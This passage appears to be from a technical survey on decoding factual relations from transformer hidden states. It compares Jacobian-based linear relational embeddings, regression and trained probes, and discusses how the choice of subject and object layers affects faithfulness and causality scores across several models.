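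A Jacobian has an advantage over regression partly because a few training pairs cannot determine the regression matrix. Eight pairs provide 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, while the matrix has 16.8 million entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the pairs perfectly. A common choice is the matrix with the smallest entries. It can only output weighted combinations of the eight training objects, so a decoder trained on eight capitals is unlikely to produce a ninth. A Jacobian avoids this limit because each reference subject yields a complete matrix, which includes the model's response in directions that no pair of training subjects would reveal.

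The comparison therefore shows that derivatives make better use of eight examples, but it does not establish how regression would do with hundreds. Lu and colleagues train on three quarters of each relation's pairs. This is still fewer pairs than there are numbers in a hidden state, so they use ridge regression, which penalises large matrix entries. It predicted held-out object states better than unpenalised regression, and its results varied less between random splits of the data.

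Regression also minimises the distance between the predicted and the actual object state rather than optimising faithfulness directly, so a prediction can be close to the right vector while the wrong token ranks first. However, the two goals agree well across relations. Lu and colleagues score a relation by how much closer the map brings the subject state to the direction of the object state, and this score correlated with first-token faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 in their four models.

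Translation requires a much stronger assumption. If adding the same vector to every musician's subject state gives the object state for the right instrument, then the difference between the object states for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens must equal the difference between their subject states, even though the subject states also reflect unrelated attributes such as birthplace.

Direct decoding requires no fitting, but it treats a middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the state by an average Jacobian before it reaches the output head. The average covers a thousand general prompts and many positions in each, so each layer has a single matrix shared by all relations. The lens has no constant term, and it needs no scaling factor β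 because the output head rescales its input, so scaling the vector doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

A matrix without a constant term can sometimes do nearly as well as a full LRE. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* found this for relations between word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7b, using the relation's own mean Jacobian as the matrix.

### A probe trained on the model's probabilities

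Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, use neither the Jacobian nor an object state. Their probe learns to reproduce the probabilities that the model assigns to a short list of answers. They test it on properties of whole sentences, such as tense. For each sentence, they run the model twice:

- They give it the sentence alone and save the hidden state s.
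- They give it the sentence with an instruction to name the tense, and save the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future".

The probe has a weight vector w and a number b for each answer y, and it turns the state into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(w_y · s + b_y) / (sum of the same expression over all allowed answers)

Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's probabilities. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they match. For tense in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has only 12,291 parameters and is trained on about 8,000 sentences.

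The approach follows a formal definition of relational linearity in *All or None* (2024). Since the target is the model's own output, the method needs no labelled facts, and a property can count as linear even when the model gets it wrong. Llama-3.1 was no better at telling opinions from facts than a rule that always gives the most common answer, yet the probe reproduced its answers with an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.)

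A probe can also match the model's probabilities without using the state if those probabilities are the same for every sentence. Valer and colleagues therefore compute a score for how uniform the model's answers are, where 1 means fully uniform. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.91 on the distinction between opinions and facts.

They give three reasons for avoiding the Jacobian:

- **Cost.** An LRE took them about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer, while their probe took about 40 minutes for all layers. At that rate, sweeping the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 would take 16 hours per relation with an LRE.
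- **Approximation error.** A first-order expansion may detect only the most strongly linear relations.
- **Sensitivity.** The LRE's score depends heavily on settings such as β, which adds another source of inconsistent results.

At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the probe matched the model's answers on tense with an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the LRE and 0.30 for a probe trained on shuffled states. The LRE did slightly better than the probe on whether a statement is true, with a score of 0.92 compared with 0.90.

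These results do not show that derivatives are the weaker method in general, because the LREs had five examples each while the probes had thousands, and the two methods used different prompts. In four of the eight combinations of model and property, the best β was 5.0, the largest Valer and colleagues tried, so a larger value might have scored higher. Their probe also depends on a short list of answers. A list of twenty languages is manageable, but a probe for people's mothers would need a separate weight vector for each of hundreds of names.

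### How the method changes the best layer

F covers more of the model when the subject layer is lower. From layer 5 of GPT-J, a single matrix must approximate more than twenty layers of attention and feed-forward processing, and errors in the derivative can build up across them. An LRE can therefore fail at a low layer even when the state encodes the fact linearly.

*R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post from 2026, tests how much of this failure comes from the derivative. It changes only how the Jacobian lens computes the derivative, leaving the model and its hidden states unchanged. For instance, it treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. In the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the modified lens first produced "basketball" from the state at "Jordan" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the original lens.

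The modification made no difference in the smallest models. These layer numbers also do not carry over to LREs, because both lenses average over general text instead of one relation. But the experiment shows that an estimator can fail to find information that a layer contains. The post also uses trained classifiers as a rough check on how early a readout is possible, and these reached near-perfect accuracy at earlier layers than the original lens. This is weak evidence about facts, because the classifiers only had to tell ten athletes apart, which is possible from their names.

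At high layers, the LRE has a different problem. Its Jacobian measures how the object state responds to the subject state, and this response disappears once the final position no longer attends to the subject. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry anything from "Davis" to "the", so the Jacobian is exactly zero and the decoder returns its constant for every musician. Regression can still find "trumpet" if the state at "Davis" encodes it linearly.

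Trained maps can also rely on patterns that play no part in the model's answer. A regression fitted on hundreds of people might predict their native language from information about their birthplace in the state, even if the model doesn't use birthplace to retrieve the language. Hernandez and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to take the matrix from the model instead of training it. Regression and trained probes are better suited to finding out what a state contains, while the LRE is better suited to approximating what the model does with it.

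The best layer depends on the decoding method as well as the model. The layers that Hernandez and colleagues report for GPT-J are the best ones for an LRE with their prompts and their β. A ridge regression or a KL-divergence probe fitted to the same model may score highest at a different depth, so each needs its own layer sweep.

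## Choosing the layer for the subject state

A layer sweep fits the same kind of decoder at several subject layers, keeps everything else fixed and compares the scores. Hernandez and colleagues ran such sweeps on GPT-J, and later studies have run them on models from 2024 and 2025. Decoders usually score higher at the middle layers than at the embedding. In the upper layers, LREs tend to fail, while trained maps often keep working.

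### Running a sweep

For a single relation, a sweep takes six steps:

1. Fix the prompt template, the object layer and the score.
2. Split the subjects into one group for fitting the decoder and another for scoring it.
3. Run the model on each prompt and save the subject state at the embedding and after every layer.
4. Fit a separate decoder at each layer, using the same fitting subjects every time.
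5. Score all the decoders on the same test subjects.
6. Repeat with other random splits and plot the average score against the layer.

If a researcher also wants to report how well the chosen layer performs, they need a third group of subjects, because the test group has already influenced the choice.

Saving the states takes little compute, since one run of the model produces them for all layers. Fitting trained maps also takes fairly little compute because they only use these saved vectors. An LRE needs a new Jacobian at every layer, but the layers can share most of the computation because a single backward pass from one entry of the object state gives that entry's derivatives with respect to the subject state at every layer. The Jacobians take a lot of memory, though. For GPT-J, all 28 contain about 470 million numbers per reference subject.

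A scale factor β that suits one layer can make another look worse than it is, because the Jacobian may underestimate the model's response more at some layers than at others. Hernandez and colleagues used β = 2.25 throughout GPT-J. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues tried six values of β at each of six layers for every relation.

Repeating the splits matters because the choice of fitting subjects also affects the score. Hernandez and colleagues fitted each decoder on 24 random sets of eight subjects. Faithfulness for capitals averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between sets. A difference of five percentage points between two layers in a single run may therefore be due to the subjects used for fitting.

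### How faithfulness rises and falls in GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues found that, with the prompt "plays the sport of", an LRE could decode GPT-J's answer from an athlete's subject state at about layer 7 to layer 17 of 28. Faithfulness dropped sharply at later layers. For other relations, faithfulness also rose up to a certain layer and then fell, but that layer varied by relation.

LREs fitted at the embedding did much worse, so the last token of a name is usually not enough to determine the answer. The relation between first names and gender is an exception. Hernandez and colleagues used a decoder that read it from the embedding and was faithful for 80% of names. A first name often indicates gender without further facts about the person, and there are only two possible answers.

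GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no decoder for the company-CEO relation exceeded 6% faithfulness at any layer. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model cannot linearly encode so many possible names at a single layer and may use several layers to retrieve them. But the number of answers can't be the only factor, because their decoder for past tenses was 95% faithful with 76 different answers.

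Decoding fails for the same relations in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The best of the 36 combinations that Rohweder and colleagues tried reached only 5% for CEOs and 7% each for fathers and mothers, but 95% for athletes' sports.

Hernandez and colleagues list one GPT-J subject layer for each of 46 relations. They chose each layer for the highest causality, so the list doesn't show which layers are best for reading. Edits stop working at lower layers than reading does, so the listed layers are low. Their median is 6 and none is above 11, although the sports decoder worked up to layer 17 in the same model. For sports, the list gives layer 6, just below the range in which faithfulness was high.

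Small differences may also determine which layer is selected. The list gives layer 3 for countries' capitals and layer 10 for their largest cities, although the two relations use many of the same countries and the capital is often the largest city. Faithfulness was high for both, at 0.88 and 0.92. The seven-layer gap is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-J looks up capitals before largest cities.

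### Why faithfulness drops in late layers

Hernandez and colleagues explain the drop by what they call a mode switch. The hidden state at "Messi" in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" contains information about Messi, but the model also uses it to predict the next token, "plays". In late layers, the state may switch to mainly encoding information for this prediction, and the model may erase facts about Messi that do not help to predict "plays".

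To test this, they removed the words that express the relation. The prompt then listed names with their sports ("LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis") and ended with "Lionel Messi", so the next token was the sport. If late layers keep only what helps to predict the next token, those layers should now keep the sport. Faithfulness kept rising through the late layers, as expected.

However, removing the relation also puts the subject state and the object state at the same token. The decoder's task then becomes easier with every layer, because less processing separates the two states. After the last layer they are the same vector, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the constant is zero. The decoder returns the object state multiplied by β. This scaling does not change which token ranks first, so faithfulness is 100% at the last layer by construction, whether or not late layers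 erase facts in ordinary prompts.

The drop could also occur because attention has already copied the subject's information to later positions. The answer then barely depends on the state at "Messi", so the Jacobian shrinks and the LRE returns much the same sport for every athlete, even if the state still contains Messi's sport.

Two results support this alternative. Agarwal's swaps of subject states in newer models almost always failed in late layers. Hernandez and colleagues also found that replacing the subject's state in GPT-J with another subject's complete state, which involves no linear approximation, became less effective at deeper layers. They suggest that earlier layers have already passed information about the original subject to later positions.

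The explanations overlap, because GPT-J answers these prompts correctly. If late layers erase the sport, attention must have read it beforehand. What remains unclear is whether the sport also disappears from the state. Three experiments on the late layers of GPT-J could help to settle this:

| Experiment | Expected result if the state no longer contains the sport | Expected result if attention has merely stopped reading it |
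|---|---|---|
| Fit a regression to the same late subject states | The regression fails too | The regression still works |
| Apply a decoder from a middle layer to late states | The decoder fails | The decoder works, unless the encoding has changed |
| List names and sports directly in the solved examples, but end with "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" | Not erased here, so the drop disappears | The drop remains |

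The third experiment changes only one of the two things that Hernandez and colleagues changed together. The solved examples lead the model to predict a sport right after "Messi", so keeping the sport in that state helps with the prediction. The final position is still at "of", so attention still has to carry the sport there. If the drop remained, it would need an explanation other than next-token prediction.

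A simpler check is to count the different tokens the decoder returns at each layer. If attention no longer carries information from the subject, the count should fall towards one. Researchers could also block attention from the final position to the subject from a chosen layer upwards. If blocking stops having an effect at about the layer where faithfulness drops, that would support the attention explanation.

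Trained probes on other models provide some evidence that late-layer states keep the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, probe scores rose through the middle layers and then levelled off, with at most a slight decline at the top. The probes read the subject state in ordinary sentences such as "Miles Davis was born in the", where the token after the name is not the answer. If the late layers erased the facts wholesale, these scores would have dropped considerably.

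The same paper also contains evidence of partial erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer model on sentences about people, companies and other subjects until it had memorised nearly all of them. A linear readout was correct for 71% of test cases at the embedding, but only 52% after the layer. For people, its accuracy fell from 85% to 57%. A shrinking Jacobian cannot explain this fall because the readout was trained. Like Hernandez and colleagues, they attribute the loss to the model having to predict the next word at the subject's position.

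Together these results suggest that late layers weaken facts in the subject's state without removing them, and that much of the sharp drop in LREs occurs because attention has already finished reading from that state. This is still uncertain because neither study compared an LRE with a trained map on the same late states of the same model.

### Sweeps on newer models

Ravfogel and colleagues fitted their probes to five models with half a billion to about 14 billion parameters, using 42 relations about five kinds of subject. Each probe is a matrix plus a constant, trained to turn the subject state into the output head's row for the first token of the correct answer. They tested each probe on subjects left out of its training data.

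The main score is the mean reciprocal rank. A correct answer counts as 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth, and the score is the average over all test cases. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Subjects | Score at layer 0 (embedding) | Score at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
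| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The middle and upper layers clearly add something that a linear probe can use. One of the relations for people is gender, where a probe that ignores the name scores at least 0.5 by always ranking the two usual answers first and second. The score of 0.44 for people at layer 0 therefore doesn't mean that the embedding contains nearly half the facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50–80% of the way through the network, but their detailed results are more spread out. Of the 25 combinations of model and subject type, five peak before 50%, four between 50% and 80%, five after 80% but before the last layer, and 11 at the last layer. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the last layer is best for all five subject types. For programming languages, the peak is between 25% and 50% in four of the five models.

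This spread is less surprising given that scores level off over many layers, so small random differences decide which layer scores highest. The plateau is therefore more informative than the peak. The reported peaks also all fall on layers numbered in multiples of four, which suggests that the sweep skipped the layers in between.

A repeat of the experiment in three of the models used facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata. Unlike the original, it included only facts that the model could recall. Decoding from the best layer ranked the correct answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The overall score peaked at about 75% of the depth in all three models and dipped slightly at the last layer.

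Rohweder and colleagues fitted LREs instead. They tried layers 5, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23 of OLMo-3-7B. Layer 17, roughly halfway through the network, was best for 15 of 28 relations, and the best layers for the other 13 were spread over the remaining five. They chose the layer on the same subjects they scored, so some of these results may be due to chance. The layers they tried were three to six apart, so they couldn't determine the best layer exactly, and they didn't test the top layers, where LREs on GPT-J failed.

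Valer and colleagues fitted their KL-divergence probe, which reads the state at the end of each sentence, at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1, the early layers were enough to decode a sentence's language and whether it is in the past, present or future tense. The probes for whether a statement is true and whether it expresses an opinion became more accurate up to the middle layers. Gemma-2 was similar except on opinions, where its answers varied too little for a meaningful test.

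In the last layers, the probe often matched the model's probabilities less closely, but for Llama-3.1 it still identified the model's top answer about as well as in earlier layers. A measure based only on the top answer can therefore miss a gradual loss of information.

The wording of the question also affected the curves. Valer and colleagues asked about truth with three pairs of answers: "True" or "False", "Valid" or "Invalid", and "Yes" or "No". The choice of pair made little difference in Llama-3.1 but changed the scores considerably in Gemma-2, most of all in the earlier layers. An early layer that works for one wording may therefore fail for another.

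### Why the best layers differ

The sweeps differ in more than the model:

| Study | Decoder | What the decoder has to reproduce | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | LRE from eight subjects | The object state | Layers 7–17 of 28 for sports |
| Rohweder and colleagues | LRE from eight subjects | The object state | Layer 17 for 15 of 28 relations |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Trained matrix and constant | The output head's row for the correct answer | Mostly the upper half, often the last layer |
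| Valer and colleagues | Trained probe | The model's probabilities for a short list of answers | Early layers for language and tense, middle layers for truth |

The choice of layer probably differs most between LREs and trained maps. The middle layers suit an LRE because its Jacobian is less reliable at low layers and shrinks at high ones. A trained map does not depend on the Jacobian, so it can keep working up to the last layer.

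The target also matters. An object state contains everything the model has computed at the final position, including the likelihood it assigns to other answers, so it differs between two athletes who play the same sport. The output head's row for "basketball" is the same vector for every basketball player, so a probe with this target only has to sort subjects by their answers. The task is even simpler when Valer and colleagues' probe decodes tense, because it distinguishes only three answers, often from the form of a verb in the sentence.

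The text before the subject may also change which layer is best. Rohweder and colleagues start with eight solved examples, which indicate the relation before the name appears. Some of Ravfogel and colleagues' sentences also give the relation first, such as "The century in which Miles Davis was born is the". Valer and colleagues take their states from a run without the question, so those states cannot reflect it. Indicating the question in advance might make the relevant fact readable at an earlier layer, but these studies do not test this separately.

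Reporting a single best relative depth would hide these differences. To find out whether facts become readable earlier in one model than in another, researchers would have to test both with the same decoder, prompts and relations.

### Using a decoder at other layers

A normal sweep fits a new decoder at every layer. It is also possible to fit one decoder at a single layer and apply it to hidden states from other layers, or from other positions in the text. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. For any hidden state h, it takes the most likely token from

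D(R(h))

where R is the relation decoder and D is the output head.

They illustrated it with the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a US senator who had previously played basketball and studied at Princeton. They applied a decoder for sports, and then one for universities, to the hidden state at every token and layer. Basketball and Princeton both appeared at his name, although the prompt mentions neither.

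Moving a decoder between layers can work because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it. If the layers above the fitting layer add a vector d to the subject state s, then

R(s + d) = R(s) + βWd

The decoder still gives the right answer as long as the extra term βWd doesn't give another token the highest score. This is likely if the new information lies mostly in directions that W maps close to zero. If later layers encode the same fact in a different direction, the decoder can fail even though the fact is still present.

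An attribute lens recovered true answers when GPT-J repeated a falsehood. Hernandez and colleagues also tested it on an equally large set of prompts that state the falsehood once and add the instruction "Repeat exactly". GPT-J got all of these facts right without the distraction.

| Prompt | True answer ranked first by GPT-J | True answer ranked first by the lens | True answer in GPT-J's top three | True answer in the lens's top three |
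|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The lens works here because its decoder is an LRE fitted on ordinary prompts, so it approximates how GPT-J produces "London" as the capital of England. An LRE fitted on the distracting prompts would instead approximate how the model produces "Oslo". The subject's state apparently remains similar enough across the two kinds of prompt for the decoder from ordinary prompts to work in most cases.

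These scores are not broken down by layer, so they do not show how far from its fitting layer a decoder still works. A researcher could measure this by fitting a decoder at each layer of GPT-J and applying it at every layer, which would give a 28 × 28 grid of scores with the ordinary sweep on its diagonal. If decoders from layers 10 to 15 still worked on states from layer 22, that would be direct evidence that the late layers keep the fact.

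The lens can mislead because it returns a token for every state, including states unrelated to the subject. A sports decoder might return "basketball" at the word "was" because its constant favours basketball. Applying the decoder to unrelated words shows which answer it gives by default, and a result at the subject's name is informative only if it differs from that default for at least some subjects.

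### A first choice of layer

For an LRE, half the number of layers is a reasonable starting point, such as layer 16 of 32. This is close to the layer that most often performed best in Rohweder and colleagues' sweep, and in GPT-J the halfway point is within the range that worked for sports. Lu and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues also read the subject at about this depth. Based on the T-REx results, a better first guess for a trained map is about three quarters of the way up.

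Researchers can then check the choice by testing a few layers around the starting point, such as layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 in a 32-layer model. If several neighbouring layers score about the same, a layer in the middle of that range is safer than the one with the highest score, because its score is less likely to drop when the prompt or the subjects change slightly.

It can be better to compare relations at the same layer. Otherwise a relation may look more linear because its layer was tuned more successfully. But a shared layer may suit some relations better than others. Repeating the comparison at a second layer shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of layer.

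Several signs suggest that the layer, or something else in the set-up, is wrong:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The LRE returns the same token for most subjects | The subject's contribution is too small compared with the constant | A larger β, then a lower layer |
| The LRE fails but a regression on the same states works | The state contains the fact, but the derivative misses it | A layer nearer the middle |
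| The decoder returns the subject's own name | The state identifies the subject, but the fact is not prominent | A higher layer, and a separate score for rare subjects |
| The embedding does as well as the chosen layer | The last token of the name is enough to guess the answer | Subjects whose names do not suggest the answer |
| The best layer is the lowest or highest one tried | The sweep is too narrow | More layers in that direction |
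| Every layer scores poorly | The relation may not be linearly readable | A different decoder or more training subjects |

A decoder can score poorly at a good layer if the test subjects are rare. Rohweder and colleagues tested their decoder for capitals at layer 17 on 22 countries. It was right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 added countries, which appear less often in text. For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, the decoders for capitals and largest cities tended to return the country's own name. For Ivory Coast and Morocco they returned "Paris", and for Switzerland "Geneva".

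Such errors may persist at every layer if the model represents rare countries less linearly than common ones, which Rohweder and colleagues consider a likely explanation. Scoring common and rare subjects separately can show whether this is happening. If decoding works well for common subjects at layer 17 but fails for rare ones at every layer tested, choosing a different subject layer will not help much.

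## Choosing the layer for the object state

Most researchers vary the subject layer and leave the object layer at the top of the model, as Hernandez and colleagues did in 2023 and Rohweder and colleagues did in 2026. Chanin and colleagues got better results with a lower object layer, but they were building classifiers, and their scores do not measure faithfulness.

### Why the final layer is the default

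The output head is trained only on final-layer states, so it can directly decode any vector that resembles one. Researchers who take the object state from the final layer can therefore measure faithfulness without any further step.

With a final-layer target, the decoder also has to account for everything the model does between the subject state and the answer. If the decoder reproduced the state at layer 20 instead, later layers could still change the answer. Fixing the object layer also leaves one fewer setting to tune.

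However, the answer often appears before the final layer, so a lower object layer can already contain it. Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier work that read a model's prediction from the last position at layers well below the final one. Some researchers applied the output head directly to the intermediate state, while others first trained an affine map to stand in for the remaining layers.

### What a one-token target leaves out

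When a model completes "San Jose is in" with "Costa Rica", the final-layer state at "in" only has to predict "Costa". The model predicts "Rica" one step later, from the state at "Costa". A decoder could reproduce the state at "in" perfectly without encoding anything about "Rica".

How much this matters depends on the model. In Chanin and colleagues' test data, 28% (933 of 3,326) of the objects that Llama2-7b got right had more than one token. For GPT-J the share was 2% (47 of 2,155), partly because it rarely got longer names right.

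### From object states to directions

Chanin and colleagues looked for a direction in the subject state that represents a concept, by which they mean a relation together with one object, such as "located in the country: France". The subject state for Paris should point further in this direction than the state for Berlin. They call such a direction a linear relational concept (LRC) and find it in six steps:

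1. Choose prompts for the relation that the model answers correctly, spread as evenly as possible over the objects, and put four solved examples before each.
2. Save the subject state and, at the object layer, the states from which the model predicts the object's tokens. Average these object states.
3. Compute the Jacobian of the averaged object state with respect to the subject state.
4. Average over the prompts to get W and b, as for a standard LRE.
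5. Compute an approximate inverse of W, written W†, which maps object states back to subject states.
6. For each object, average W†(o − b) over its training prompts and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction v.

For "San Jose is in Costa Rica", step 2 averages the state at "in", which predicts "Costa", and the state at "Costa", which predicts "Rica". A single-token object has only one such state, so averaging changes nothing. The method does not need the scale factor β because step 6 removes any difference in length.

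Step 5 uses a low-rank inverse because W shrinks some directions almost to zero. An exact inverse would stretch those directions enormously and mostly amplify noise. Chanin and colleagues therefore keep only the 192 directions, out of 4,096, to which W responds most strongly. In Llama2-7b, performance peaked at around 200 directions.

The method classifies a new subject with state s by computing the dot product v · s for each object and choosing the object with the highest value. The object states are used only to find directions at the subject layer and never pass through the output head, so they can come from any layer above the subject layer.

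The examples used to fit W should include different objects. When Chanin and colleagues fitted W and b to a single example, accuracy was 0.69 if that example had a different object from the concept, but only 0.31 if it had the same one. They suspect that different objects have a regularising effect, but leave the question open.

The formula suggests another explanation for objects with only one training example, which are common in the dataset. With one example, b = o − Ws. If the direction comes from that same example, then

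W†(o − b) = W†Ws

The object state has cancelled out, leaving a filtered copy of one subject's state, which includes everything about Paris that is unrelated to France.

### Results with an earlier object layer

Chanin and colleagues tested the method on Llama2-7b with subject layer 17 and object layer 21, and on GPT-J with layers 14 and 20. They split the subjects of each relation in half for training and testing, and repeated this with five random seeds. Every object needed at least one training example, so they excluded one-to-one relations. They fitted each LRE on 20 examples and gave every relation equal weight in the average.

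| Method | Llama2-7b accuracy | Llama2-7b causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC, earlier object layer, all object tokens | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC, final layer, first object token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average of the subject states for each object | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, on the subject states alone. On Llama2-7b, the SVM was almost as accurate as the LRC with a final-layer target, so nearly all of the LRC's accuracy advantage over the SVM on this model came from changing the target layer.

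But the two LRC variants differ in both the object layer and how they handle the object's tokens, so the table alone cannot show how much of the seven-point gain on Llama2-7b comes from using layer 21 and how much from averaging over those tokens.

Separate sweeps for single-token and multi-token objects help distinguish the effect of the layer from the effect of averaging over tokens. Chanin and colleagues kept the subject layer at 17 and varied the object layer from 18 to 31, the final layer. Earlier object layers improved performance for both kinds of object, especially multi-token ones. Since averaging makes no difference to a single-token object, its gain must come from the layer. The multi-token sweep also changes only the layer, so it does not show how much averaging helps at any given layer. Measuring that would require a variant that uses only the object's first token at layer 21.

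GPT-J's results also suggest that the layer matters by itself, because nearly all of its objects have a single token. But its gain from 0.78 to 0.81 is small, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. The few multi-token objects could also have a disproportionate effect if they are concentrated in small relations, which count as much as large ones.

Weighting relations equally also affects the comparison with the support vector machine. On GPT-J, the LRC leads by 0.81 to 0.75 with this weighting. When each test subject counts equally instead, both methods average about 0.80 over the five seeds, so the LRC's advantage comes mainly from relations with few subjects. On Llama2-7b, the LRC still leads by 0.84 to 0.81 when subjects count equally. Chanin and colleagues do not report the final-layer variant with subjects weighted equally, so its gap to the main method might also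 change.

### Why an earlier layer might help

The final layer may be a poor target because its state is specialised for predicting one token. For a name like "Costa Rica", the final-layer state at "Costa" mainly predicts "Rica", which is likely after "Costa" whatever the subject. Including this state in the average may therefore add little information about San Jose. At layer 21, the states may still represent the country as a whole, which would explain why multi-token objects benefit more.

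The LRC's gain for single-token objects could instead come from a more accurate Jacobian approximation, even if the object state is no more informative at layer 21 than at layer 31. With the earlier object layer, the Jacobian has to approximate only four layers of the model (17 to 21) instead of 14 (17 to 31).

Fitting a regression to both object layers would help to separate these explanations, because regression does not use the Jacobian. If the advantage of layer 21 disappeared, the linear approximation would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the object states at layer 21 would probably be better suited to finding the directions.

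An earlier object layer did not improve edits. Causality was the same for both variants on Llama2-7b and slightly higher with the final layer on GPT-J (0.86 compared with 0.84). This may be because causality depends on which token the model outputs, which the final-layer state determines. The difference on GPT-J is small, so it is weak evidence for preferring the final layer when editing.

### Scores that no longer compare

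Faithfulness is not directly defined when the object state comes from an earlier layer. The decoder then approximates a layer-21 state, but the output head is designed for final-layer states. If the head returns the wrong token, either the decoder has failed or the intermediate state is correct and the head has mapped it to the wrong token.

The accuracy of 0.81 is not comparable with the average faithfulness of 0.59 that Hernandez and colleagues measured on GPT-J. An LRC chooses among the objects in its training data, while a standard LRE has to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary. For a relation with two equally common objects, guessing gives an LRC 50% accuracy. An LRC also cannot return an object that has no training example, such as the capital of a country missing from that data.

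There are two ways to make decoders with different object layers comparable. One is to train an affine map from layer-21 states to final-layer states and apply it to the decoder's output. Two affine maps composed are still affine, so the result is again a final-layer decoder, and its faithfulness has the usual meaning. But errors in either map could now cause a low score.

The other way is to insert the decoder's output into the model at layer 21 and let the remaining layers run. This needs a control, because attention in those layers can still use information from the original subject. If a researcher inserts the predicted state for Miles Davis into a prompt about Miles Davis, the model might answer "trumpet" even if the decoder has failed. Inserting that state into a prompt about Cat Stevens is a better test, since the rest of the prompt would favour "guitar".

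### Word forms and the final layer

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita took the object state from the final layer, as is standard. In GPT-J, they took the subject state from layers 3 to 9. Their data came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, covering word forms, facts and word meanings.

They compared the full LRE with the mean Jacobian alone, without a constant.

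| Relations | Faithfulness with the matrix alone | Faithfulness with the full LRE |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| The other relations | 40% | 61% |

These are best-case figures, because Xia and Kalita took the best subject layer in each of four runs and averaged the results. They also used β = 7 for the LRE, which they found to be best for this dataset. This is about three times the value Hernandez and colleagues used for the same model.

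The constant mattered much less for word forms than for the other relations. The contrast was similar in Llama-7b across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. For plurals, faithfulness was 56% with the matrix alone and 68% with the LRE. For the colours of things, the figures were 19% and 70%.

A one-token target works well for word forms when the whole answer is a single token, but English suffixes often split off. Xia and Kalita checked whether the top prediction of the matrix alone was the full word or only its stem:

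| Relation | Full correct form | Stem only | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun → plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb → noun in "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective → noun in "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

For plurals, the decoder clearly produced the new form, including irregular ones such as "children". For nouns in "-ness", it usually returned only a stem. If the model also starts the word with that stem, the decoder counts as faithful, even though the score does not test whether it encodes "-ness". With prefixes, the first token may contain only the prefix, so the score may not test the rest of the word. The correct answers in the "un-" relation begin with just seven different tokens.

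The 90% figure therefore shows that a final-layer target works for the first token of many word forms. Xia and Kalita did not vary the object layer, so they did not test whether another layer would work better. Averaging over all of the answer's tokens at an earlier layer might show whether the decoder also encodes the suffix.

### Targets without an object state

A researcher can avoid choosing an object layer by aiming directly at the output head's row for the answer, as Ravfogel and colleagues do with their probes in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Training minimises

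1 − cos(Ws + b, output-head row for the object's first token)

The cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors. When Ravfogel and colleagues minimised the squared distance instead, the predicted vectors collapsed in length. The group also restricted W to rank 512, which reduces the number of values to learn.

They describe this target as strictly more demanding than the final-layer state. An LRE only has to produce a vector from which the output head ranks the right token first. That vector need not be close to the token's row, whereas their probe has to point towards the row itself. But their task is easier in another respect, because all subjects with the same answer share one row. They also train the probe on many more examples than a standard LRE uses. The probe's success therefore does not show that a decoder for the final-layer state would perform poorly if trained on the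 same data.

This target avoids the need to choose an object layer, but multi-token names are still a problem because the row for "Costa", like the final-layer state, need not contain information about "Rica". The dataset's answer determines which row is used, so the probe tests whether the subject state contains the correct fact. To approximate the model's own answers instead, a researcher could use the row for the model's top token.

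The KL-divergence probe that Valer and colleagues use replaces the object state with the model's probabilities for a short list of answers. Its relation to a final-layer decoder is easy to derive. Suppose that an affine map predicts the final-layer state exactly, so o = As + c, and write g for the output-head row of one answer. Leaving aside the rescaling before the output head, the score for that answer is

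g · o = (Aᵀg) · s + g · c

This score is linear in the subject state, with weight vector Aᵀg and constant g · c, so a perfect final-layer decoder always gives a perfect probe.

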